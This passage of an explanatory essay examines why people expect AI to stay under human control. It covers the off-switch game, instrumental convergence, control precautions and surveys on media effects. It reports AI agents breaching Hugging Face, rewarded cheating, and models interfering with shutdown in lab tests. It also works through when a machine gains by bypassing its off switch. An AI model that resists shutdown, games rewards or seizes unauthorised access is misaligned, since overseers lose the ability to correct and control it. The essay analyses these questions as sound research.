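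The best reply is that people can shape behaviour without writing every rule, as they do when they train dogs. One respondent thought companies "clearly can control exactly what it does", because chatbots filter out illegal and sexual content. The filters work most of the time, but users keep finding ways round them, so the control is not exact. Developers also train systems by rewarding what they can measure, which may not be what they want. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI found that it had been rewarding complex forms of cheating. So people who believe that trained systems are subordinate by nature are in effect predicting that engineers will do their job well.

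### "Just be shut off"

Another respondent didn't see why "the computer running the supposed dangerous AI" couldn't "just be shut off". This is a good question, because every AI runs on hardware that somebody owns, in a building that supplies its power. In a 1951 radio talk, Turing mentioned "turning off the power at strategic moments" as a way to keep machines subservient, though he thought humanity should still feel "greatly humbled".

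Some of the difficulties of shutting down an AI system are ordinary. *The Off Switch*, a set of slides by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell, lists two: a shutdown may be expensive, and it may be hard to tell whether one is necessary. A hospital that admits patients through an AI system, for example, can't turn it off without disrupting admissions.

Wiener was more worried about the second difficulty. He compared it to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but he can't sense where his limbs are, so he can't stand up. An operator may likewise have a working switch but lack the information to know he should use it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Nothing prevents the owner from stopping production, but unsold bottles bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. OpenAI was in a similar position in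 July 2026, before it noticed what its agents were doing to Hugging Face.

Hadfield-Menell's slides also list an "extraordinary" difficulty, that the AI may act to prevent its own shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to study when an AI would have a reason to do so.

In the game, a robot wants whatever is best for a human but isn't sure whether an action it is considering is good for her. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide. She knows what the action is worth to her and can allow it or press the off switch. Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

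| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the human decide | +10 | 0 | +6 |

Letting her decide is best because her veto removes the bad outcome and keeps the good one. The researchers call the robot's incentive to defer Δ, and define it as the value of deferring minus the value of the best alternative:

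Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here U is what the action is worth, π(U) is the probability that the human allows it, and E is the average over the values of U the robot thinks possible. In the example, Δ is 6 − 0 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, Δ is never negative. It is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

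Now suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth +10. Acting and deferring to a perfect human both give 10, so the robot gains nothing by deferring. If it expects the human to wrongly stop it one time in 20, deferring gives only 9.5, and it does better to bypass the switch. A robot that is certain but wrong would make the same calculation, and that is when people would need the switch.

People make mistakes, and sometimes a machine shouldn't defer to them. The researchers' example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the model to any pattern of beliefs and human errors. Whether the machine should defer then depends on how much it trusts its own judgement and the human's.

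For example, a robot might be 90 percent sure that an action is worth +10 and think there is a 10 percent chance that it is worth −20. Acting is worth 7 on average. If the human judges correctly with probability *q*, deferring is worth

0.9 × 10 × *q* − 0.1 × 20 × (1 − *q*) = 11*q* − 2

which is more than 7 only if *q* is above 9/11, or about 82 percent. A machine that becomes better informed than its supervisors, or merely thinks it has, therefore has less and less reason to let them overrule it.

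The game shows that a machine with a goal, even a benevolent one, doesn't necessarily accept an off switch. It can't be used to predict what today's language models will do, because developers don't build them to calculate a human's benefit in this way. In laboratory tests since 2025, some language models have interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, while others have allowed the shutdown.

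Engineers can put the off switch where the software can't reach it, such as on the wall of the data centre. This is a sound precaution as long as the AI runs in a known place and the people near the switch know what is happening and are willing to accept the consequences of shutting it down.

### No wishes and no body

Several respondents thought AI could not be dangerous because it isn't conscious. One saw no "reason to take over" for something that feels no emotion. The serious argument behind this is that people fear death and seek power because evolution favoured ancestors who did, while machines have no such history and would have these drives only if somebody put them there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that some people have likewise argued that an AI has no reason to resist being switched off unless someone programs it to preserve itself.

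The usual objection is that a goal is enough to give an AI a reason to keep itself running. It doesn't need to feel fear, just as a chess program guards its king without feeling any. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that staying in operation helps with almost any goal, and Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game, points out that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation.

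This objection applies only to a system that pursues some goal persistently, whether or not the system is conscious. A chatbot that answers one question and stops may have little use for self-preservation, while an AI agent in the middle of a week-long task may have more.

People who warn about AI have contributed to the confusion. Many of the academic papers Bareis and colleagues reviewed rely on machine consciousness, and one stipulated that AI will develop motivations as it becomes aware of its "own mortality". Readers of such arguments are right to ask for evidence that machines can be aware of anything.

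Only two respondents mentioned that AI has no body, but Richards and colleagues defend a version of this argument. They write that AI "cannot physically hunt us" and that robotics is developing far more slowly than AI. To kill large numbers of people, an AI would need control of weapons of mass destruction, which governments can refuse to give it.

However, software can act through anything connected to it, including bank accounts, factory controls and people it can email. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, did not require a robot. Richards and colleagues consider whether an AI might manipulate people into building power stations or deploying weapons. They would respond with public education and better software, as companies already do against phishing. That may work against AI systems about as persuasive as today's fraudsters, but it's much less certain to work against the superintelligence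 their essay assumes for the sake of argument. Their argument about weapons is stronger, because governments can choose now to keep AI away from them.

### "AI will always rely on humans"

The claim that AI depends on people is stronger than the one about bodies. Richards and colleagues list what AI needs from people: mines, shipping, power stations, chip factories, data centres and undersea cables. They argue that a superintelligent AI would presumably know this and would protect humanity for the same reason that humanity should protect the plants that produce its oxygen. People who warn about loss of control rarely address this dependence. Bareis and colleagues found that almost none of the 81 papers discussed the material and economic conditions for such a future. In one exception, Thorstad argued that any route to better AI eventually runs into resource limits and the laws of physics.

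But it is possible to depend on people without obeying them. A king depends on farmers for every meal and may still tax them into poverty. Wiener gave the example of a clever Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman, and said the slave must often have dominated his master. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," he wrote. Richards and colleagues' argument shows at most that an AI would want people alive and working. That is a reasonable reply to the extinction warning they were writing against, but it leaves open whether people could still correct or restrain the AI.

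The word "always" is also a problem. Richards and colleagues acknowledge that if the whole chain from mining to data centres were automated, a superintelligent AI might decide that people were superfluous. They don't expect this in the foreseeable future, and they think every major step towards it would be a natural point for people to intervene. But each step would also be a profitable investment for somebody, and none would obviously be the one at which to stop.

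### Regulation and "AI as Normal Technology"

One respondent was not worried "as long as AI is being regulated". "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best expert case for expecting rules and precautions to work. Narayanan had also helped write one of the replies to the 2023 extinction statement.

They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world but took decades to do it. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products. Adoption is slow, especially where mistakes can kill, because organisations have to change how they work and regulators ask for evidence. This gives people time to discover failures while they are still small.

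Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, which is what a system is able to do, from power, which is its ability to change the world around it. A brilliant strategist locked in a room without a telephone is very capable but has almost no power. Many warnings about AI rest on the assumption that capability brings power. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people decide how much power to hand over, so they can keep control without making an AI's goals perfect. People can audit the AI, monitor it, install automatic cut-outs that halt it when it behaves oddly, and give it only the access that its task requires. In the furniture shop, limiting access would have saved the customer database however clever the agent was. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of supervising AI.

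Critics can object that some capabilities give a system power. A system that is good at finding security flaws can obtain access that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the company had isolated its test badly and could still shut the agents down. The incident supports their advice about precautions, but it also shows that a leading AI company may not follow it.

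People also give AI power voluntarily. An agent that can reach every server is more useful than one that keeps asking for permission, and a firm whose competitors have stopped requiring permission will be tempted to do the same. Even if most of the economy adopts AI slowly, an AI company can give its newest system wide access to the company's computers on the first day.

Speed also makes AI harder to control. Wiener warned that human criticism of a fast machine "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". A supervisor who approves a thousand actions an hour has little control over them. Automatic monitors can help, but someone has to check any monitor that is itself an AI.

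Much of this disagreement depends on whether people will be able to learn from their failures. Aviation became safe through a long series of terrible crashes, because people could recover from each one and learn from it. If failures of AI control are also recoverable, ordinary regulation and engineering will probably catch up with them, but they may come too late if an early failure could be permanent. In either case, the essay argues that people can keep control by working at it, which is different from assuming that AI will stay subordinate whatever they do.

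### What AI experts believe

Many experts share the public's reasons. For his survey of 111 of them, Field took transcripts of 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers and used the language model Claude to extract their objections to warnings about AI. He turned the nine most common into statements. Three of them concern control, and the averages show agreement on his five-point scale:

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
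|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Respondents who agreed with the first statement tended to agree with the second, and to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. Those with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected AI to develop drives for self-preservation and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe. Views about control also correlated with whether and how soon respondents wanted artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best humans. Those who wanted it soon averaged 3.4 on the off-switch statement, while those who never wanted it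 built averaged 1.8.

Field also asked how well people knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. Most knew the safety terms poorly. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 58 percent were equally unfamiliar with scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. According to the paper's abstract, only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

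People who knew AI safety terms were less likely to see AI as a controllable tool. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Of those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29 percent expected future AIs to be tools without goals, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research.

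The safety researchers in the sample, who naturally know the terms, account for part of the gap. There are probably seven of them, since every average in their column is a whole number of sevenths. If so, their average of 1.29 on the off-switch statement means that none of them agreed with it. About 26 of the 111 respondents knew scalable oversight, and about four of those agreed with the statement. Without the seven researchers, about four of 19 agreed, or 21 percent. This leaves a smaller gap, based on only a handful of people.

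The gap also doesn't show whether the knowledge or the worry came first. Someone who already fears losing control of AI has a reason to read about scalable oversight, and someone who thinks the fear is silly won't bother. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was also only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Field also found that the most worried respondents knew slightly less about machine learning.

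Information may matter most to people who have had little of it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and discussion at Harvard University, where the audience's median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI developed unimpeded rose from 50 to 70 percent. People less familiar with the subject tended to change their estimates more (a correlation of −0.38). But they had chosen to attend an event on AI risk, and a good speaker can easily sway someone with no settled opinion, whether or not the speaker is right.

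### Psychological explanations

People may expect to stay in control for reasons that have little to do with evidence. Turing suspected this in 1950, when he described the "heads in the sand" objection that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we had better hope they can't. He connected it with the wish to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation. He expected this wish to be strongest among intellectuals, who value thinking most, and thought they needed consolation more than refutation.

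The wish to see humans as special could well support a belief that humans will keep control of AI, but researchers don't seem to have tested this. They would need to measure how special people think humans are and see whether that predicts what they expect of a highly capable AI. People who see humans as special might instead doubt that AI will ever be very capable, which is a different belief.

The evidence for familiarity as an explanation is slightly better. People tend to judge future machines by the ones they know, and Wiener complained that the public still held assumptions from an age when machines supplied only physical power. One of Rethink Priorities' respondents was calm about AI because Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't reliably take down a text message. The gap Gallup found between daily users of AI and people who never use it fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.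 An experiment could test the explanation by giving a random half of a group of non-users a chatbot for several months.

People may also avoid thinking about AI risk because it frightens them. Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* lists "mortality avoidance" among the barriers that keep people from engaging with warnings of extinction, along with exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk mobilised people least in every demographic group, while those about risks to jobs and children mobilised them most. Avoidance could explain this result, but people might also find extinction implausible or remote, or think they can do nothing about it.

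The astronomer Martin Rees, quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), offered another explanation. With so many sensational science stories and films about the end of the world, he wrote, "it may be hard to persuade the wide public that real catastrophes could arise".

None of these explanations makes the belief false, and people who fear AI also have psychological motives. But the explanations do affect what would change someone's mind. Rethink Priorities warns that its respondents may have thought of their reasons only after being asked, in which case refuting a reason would not change the belief. It proposes correcting a specific misconception, such as the idea that AI can do nothing unless a person tells it to, and then measuring whether people become more concerned.

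## Does news coverage change what people believe about AI risk?

Rethink Priorities suggests correcting a misconception and then measuring people's concern. This would test for a media effect, which is a change in what people know, believe or feel because of what they read, hear or watch. Writers on AI often assume such effects exist. Zhou and colleagues open their paper on language models in health with "Representation shapes public attitudes and behaviors", although they measured how the media describe the models, not how readers respond. Researchers who did study readers mostly found small effects, and none of them directly tested whether news changes the belief that AI will stay under human control.

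### Experiments, correlations and repeated polls

In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike in age, politics and how worried they already were. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the texts caused the difference. The weakness is that the experimenter chooses the text and participants have to look at it. At home, the same person might scroll past the article, hear a friend mock it or read ten others that month.

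In a correlational survey, people report which news they follow and what they think about AI. This captures habits built up over years, which no experiment can do, but it can't show whether the news shaped people's opinions or their opinions led them to choose that news.

Pollsters can also ask the same question before and after an event. The change in answers reflects everything people saw and heard in between, including from friends. But it doesn't separate the effect of the coverage from the effect of the event itself, or of anything else that happened in the same months. If worry about AI rises in a month with a hacking scandal and large layoffs, researchers can't tell from the poll which was responsible.

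### Do stories about extinction distract from present harms?

The best experimental evidence concerns the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) lays out the argument behind this complaint, which is that talk of existential risk supposedly has effects, such as more hype and investment and more prominence for technology executives, that draw attention from harms AI causes now. The paper examines whether the talk caused each effect and whether the effect distracts anyone. It suggests, for example, that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment. But it acknowledges that some distraction could occur if warnings were very abstract, concerned only future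 systems and explicitly played down current harms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the part of the complaint that concerns individual readers. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants recruited through Prolific:

- Study 1, in February, had 3,000 participants in the United States.
- Study 2, in May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.
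- Study 3, in June, had 4,800 in the United States.

Each participant saw either five headlines with their opening lines or no headlines. One group's headlines were about existential risks, another's about immediate risks, and a third's about AI's benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines and opening lines would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

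Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits by how likely AI was to cause each one or be capable of causing it, which the researchers call "capability". After Study 1, the researchers realised that this question might be mixing likelihood with impact, so in Studies 2 and 3 they also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened.

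The table shows the effects that the article reports for the extinction headlines. The last column gives the p-value, which is how often a difference at least that large would occur by chance if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at that threshold about three or four of them (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5) would appear to be confirmed even if none were true. They therefore also reported p-values adjusted for the number of tests, which the table shows.

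| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
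| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about extinction made people think AI was slightly more capable of causing it. The average rating rose by 0.25 on a five-point scale, the same as if one reader in four had moved up one step and the rest had not changed. On the ten-point scale, the effect was even smaller relative to the scale's length, and it was no longer statistically significant after the adjustment.

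If extinction stories distracted people, the effects on immediate harms would be negative, but six of the seven are positive. The exception is the −0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect was +0.11 in Study 3, which repeated the test with more people. The unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95 percent margin of about 0.29 either way, so the true effect probably lay between −0.18 and +0.40. That range is consistent with a slight distraction, but not with one as large as the Study 2 estimate.

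In every group of Study 3, people rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and immediate harms as more likely. "The public discourse shouldn't be 'either-or'," Gilardi said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Participants also thought existential risks would be about as significant as immediate ones if they occurred, which is odd if they were picturing the end of humanity. Perhaps many had already rated the immediate harms near the top of the scale, or perhaps they didn't take the existential statements literally.

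### What a few headlines can't test

Participants saw five headlines once and answered questions immediately afterwards. Such effects may fade within days, or build up if someone reads similar stories every week. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* cites a review of longer studies, which concluded that the effects of news framing "persist beyond initial exposure". But that review covered news framing in general, and nobody knows how long the effect of extinction headlines lasts.

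Also, the comparison group read nothing, so part of the +0.18 for immediate harms in Study 1 may come from participants having just thought about AI and danger of any kind.

Distraction could also occur within institutions, where surveys of the public wouldn't detect it. A government might move ten inspectors from hiring software to catastrophic risk without any change in voters' opinions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* says Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such displacement probably hasn't happened. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*,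 a post on the forum LessWrong, treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That conclusion is too strong, because the experiments tested only readers, not government institutions.

Other evidence about individuals agrees with the experiments. In *Study Report*, written for the website Clearer Thinking, Travis M. asked 403 Americans in October 2025 how concerned they were about 16 possible problems with AI, from deepfakes to superintelligence. Every pair of concerns was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48. If people had a fixed amount of worry, those more worried about superintelligence should have been less worried about job losses. Some of the correlation may only reflect a habit of choosing high numbers, but the results don't support the idea that worries compete.

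Concern about extinction also did not replace concern about other dangers after the warnings of September 2026. In a national poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers and 65 percent saw a high risk to many jobs, but 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction.

### Does it matter how journalists word it?

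Critics of agent wording say that verbs such as "decided" and "wanted" make people believe that AI is beyond human control. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tested this on 815 people. They answered a survey, read a packet of text and then answered again. The questions covered:

- whether the user, the developer or the AI itself is most responsible for harm
- how far they agreed with statements of concern about humans losing control to AI
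- whether AI will replace workers
- how well safety testing works
- whether AI is mostly good or bad for society

Participants also wrote about AI in their own words so the researchers could see whether they had picked up humanlike language from what they read.

Humanlike wording had no substantial effect, while a text about the dangers of AI did shift people's views. This suggests that what an article reports about AI matters more than whether it uses "decided" or "produced". The result weakens the case made by Brookings and by Bender and Inie, but doesn't refute it. Participants had already seen several years of reports about what chatbots "said" and "thought", so one more packet could hardly add much. An experiment of this size could also miss a small effect that matters when millions of people encounter such wording every day. And the case against describing AI as an agent rests partly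 on accuracy, which doesn't depend on whether readers are misled.

How much an AI does by itself seems to affect whom people hold responsible for harm. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), about 160 people judged the roles of a human user, a language model and an "agentic tool" (software that can take actions) in a harmful outcome. On average, they rated the tool as more of a cause than the person (67.6 against 56.9), but they didn't blame it significantly more. The causal ratings depended far more on whether participants read a version with low or medium AI agency than on which party they were rating. The effect sizes (partial eta squared) were 0.48 for the version's influence on how participants divided causation among the parties and 0.05 for the overall difference between the parties.

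In the furniture shop case, this would mean that readers draw different conclusions from a story in which the agent found and used a password than from one in which a worker typed the wrong command. They should, since those are different events. We can learn less from the experiment about how two headlines for the same event would affect readers.

Metaphors have had less testing. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected the metaphors people use for AI, on the theory that a metaphor can reveal attitudes they find hard to state directly. But the study did not give people a metaphor and measure its effect, and a person who calls AI a thief may have got the idea from somewhere other than the news. None of these experiments varied pictures either, so the effect of illustrating stories with humanoid robots is unknown.

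More detail doesn't clearly make people more worried. Travis M. gave a random half of his participants a one-sentence definition of each problem and the other half the same definition with a longer description and examples. The longer description of superintelligence, for instance, explained why a machine told to make as much money as possible would try to stop anyone from switching it off. People who read the longer versions were 0.14 points more concerned on a scale from 0 to 4, but the difference was not statistically significant. He concluded that the extra information "made no difference".

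The numbers don't justify so firm a conclusion. Three-quarters of participants had an average concern above 2, and the median was 2.63, which suggests a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 0.93. With groups of 200 and 203, the margin of error on the difference is then roughly

1.96 × 0.93 × √(1/200 + 1/203) ≈ 0.18

so the true effect could be anything from −0.04 to +0.32. That range includes an effect as large as the one Hoes and Gilardi found with their headlines. Both halves of the sample had also read about 16 dangers, so the experiment can't show what reading about them does compared with reading nothing.

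No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether people believe AI will stay under human control. Hoes and Gilardi's 19 outcomes include AI's "perceived power" but no expectation about human control. *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation* deals with people's attitudes to generative AI in health consultations and how risky they think it is. The study of humanlike wording comes closest with its statements of concern about losing control, but people can be concerned about losing control without expecting it to happen.

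### Do people who follow AI news think differently?

*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Paul Brewer and colleagues, correlated Americans' media habits and conversations with their opinions of AI. The study predates ChatGPT, and most people had not yet used a chatbot, so its results are now mainly of historical interest.

A later study, *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, compared Americans' views of AI scientists with their views of climate scientists and scientists in general. It used five scales, including credibility and benefit, and tracked which media people followed. People viewed AI scientists most negatively, and their biggest concern was that the scientists' work might have unintended consequences. Opinions did not improve between 2024 and 2025, although more Americans were using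 AI. The researchers note that the concern about unintended consequences is consistent with the media's growing focus on danger, but they leave the question of whether media exposure causes it to future studies.

Their caution is justified, because people choose their news. Imagine 200 people, of whom 100 are worried about AI and 100 are calm. Sixty of the worried ones follow news about AI risk, since it concerns something they fear, and so do 30 of the calm ones. A pollster would find the following:

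| | Worried | Calm | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow AI risk news | 60 | 30 | 67% |
| Don't follow it | 40 | 70 | 36% |

In this example, people who follow the news are almost twice as likely to be worried, even though nothing they read changed their minds. The opposite bias is also possible. If frightened people avoid the subject, those who follow it will be calmer than everyone else, which could hide a real effect of alarming news.

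Adjusting for age, education and politics helps only if those traits explain why some people choose to follow the news. Interviewing the same people several times is better, because researchers can then compare people who were equally worried in the spring and see whether those who read more AI news at that time became more worried by the autumn. Researchers could go further and pay a random selection of people to subscribe to a newspaper that covers AI closely.

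### Opinion before and after the summer of 2026

The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 and the warnings from AI company staff in September should have been a good test of whether news changes opinion, because the public noticed at least some of the coverage. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 69 percent of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

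Several pollsters have repeated the same question over time. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) goes back to 2021, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) to 2023. Fox News compared registered voters polled in December 2025 with voters polled two years earlier. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed largely the same people twice for *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026). Quinnipiac's earlier figures come from Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026).

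| Poll | Share who said | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | They are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021), 52% (June 2026) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| Fox News | They are extremely or very worried about AI | 56% (2023), 63% (December 2025) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
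| Annenberg | AI will have a negative impact on the US over ten years | 41.9% (February–March 2026), 39.5% (June–July 2026) |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | AI has a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026), 39% (September 2026) |

Americans have become more negative about AI since 2021, but most of the change in these figures came before the breach. Pew finished interviewing on 28 June and Annenberg on 19 July, two days before OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own. Both Reuters/Ipsos readings were taken after the admission.

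Only Quinnipiac's last two figures clearly come from before and after the summer, and they show no increase in the share of people who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. That share had risen by 11 points in the year to March 2026, when Quinnipiac polled 1,397 adults (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). After a summer of news about runaway agents, it was 2 points lower, which Quinnipiac calls "little changed". However, a question about daily life may miss the effect of this news, since a break-in at a company that few people had heard of doesn't affect their day. Someone could have become much more doubtful that AI would stay under human control and still have given Quinnipiac the same answer.

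The Reuters/Ipsos rise from 36 to 39 percent looks like the kind of change one would expect after such a summer. *The Straits Times* reported that 39 percent was the highest figure since the question began in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August one was the same size, the 95 percent margin on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277) ≈ 0.038

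or nearly 4 percentage points. The true change could therefore be anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7, and opinion may not have moved at all. Each poll would have needed about 2,000 respondents for a 3-point rise to reach the usual threshold. Being the highest figure in a short series is also weak evidence, because one month has to be the highest even if nothing but luck separates them.

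Annenberg's method is better at detecting change because it interviewed the same 1,241 people twice, four months apart, so differences between samples don't affect the comparison. The share expecting a negative impact on the country fell by 1.4 points (95 percent interval −5.1 to +2.3), while opposition to new data centres in their own area rose by 12.5 points (9.0 to 16.1).

So people can change their minds about AI within a few months, and they did so about data centres, which affect them locally. Local journalism may have contributed, but the big content analyses left it out, so nobody has counted its coverage of data centres. People also see building sites and electricity bills for themselves, and a campaign against a data centre doesn't depend on newspapers. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI was 78 percent in the first wave and 76 percent in the second, so a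 general surge of AI news can't explain the change.

Gallup's polls don't fit easily with the idea that alarming coverage simply makes people alarmed. English-language reporting focused more on danger after ChatGPT's launch, but the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025. Many people tried the technology in those years and may have trusted their own experience more than the news. The share rose again to 39 percent in 2026, but Gallup's summary doesn't give the interview dates, so we can't attribute the rise to the summer's events. The rise was steepest among adults under 30, from 36 to 47 percent in a year, and the share of them expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose by 13 points. A bad year for young people looking for work could explain these changes at least as well as anything they read about runaway agents.

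Pew's figures are more consistent with a media effect. Among people aged 30 and over, concern rose mainly between 2021 and 2023, when ChatGPT came out and news coverage of AI multiplied. But because these happened together, Pew's data can't separate their effects.

The repeated polls don't include a question about control. Asking YouGov's October 2025 question again after the breach would have been a direct test, but no pollster appears to have done so.

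### Do warnings of extinction move people to act?

Campaigners care more about whether people sign petitions, write to politicians or vote differently than about what they tell pollsters. Philip Trippenbach and his co-authors want the public to demand AI regulation. In a paper published by the Centre for Future Generations and written with the Seismic Foundation and the agency Blue State, they argue that warnings of extinction are a poor way to achieve this. They point out that such warnings had been prominent for three years by November 2025 without producing a mass movement. Concern about losing control of AI had stayed at around 60 percent in various polls. Few people searched Google for "AI extinction", and searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on young people who had killed themselves after confiding in chatbots.

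The paper names the fear of death, the difficulty of grasping exponential growth, and the self-reference effect, in which people remember and engage with information better when they can relate it to themselves. Parents can imagine losing a child, but apart from films they have no experience that resembles an AI takeover.

In the paper's own test, messages about jobs and children did best and those about existential risk did worst. The test used a technique called maximum difference scaling. The researchers wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

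This method is good at ranking messages, but the ranking doesn't show whether any of them motivates people to act. One theme would come first and another last whether all of the messages did or none did. The test had no comparison group that saw no message, so it can't show whether an extinction message makes a person more willing to act, less willing or neither. The researchers also didn't count petitions signed or letters sent.

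The ranking also depends on only three messages per theme, so one unpopular message can lower a theme's average. This happened to mental health, because respondents disliked a line about an AI therapist. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

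Jobs may not be such a good theme for campaigners either, because a message can come first in the ranking without mobilising people. In the paper's focus groups, people cared a lot about losing work to AI but rarely saw it as a reason for political action. They often felt it was up to them to retrain.

The authors admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that their psychological explanations apply to AI. They also discuss a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which depicted a nuclear war and affected public opinion even though no viewer had lived through one. They reply that everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If they are right, warnings about AI are less effective because the danger is unfamiliar, not because it involves death, and they could become more effective as real incidents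 give people something to picture.

Two experiments by people interested in existential risk had more encouraging results for those who want to warn about it. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x risk* describes a survey experiment with 1,200 Americans, who read either one of three articles about the danger of powerful AI or no such article. The articles made the same basic case but differed in emotional tone. The frightening version raised support for a six-month pause in AI development the most, contrary to what one would expect if fear of death made people dismiss the message. Readers of the frightening and hopeful versions were also more inclined to look for information and talk about the subject, though these effects were fairly small.

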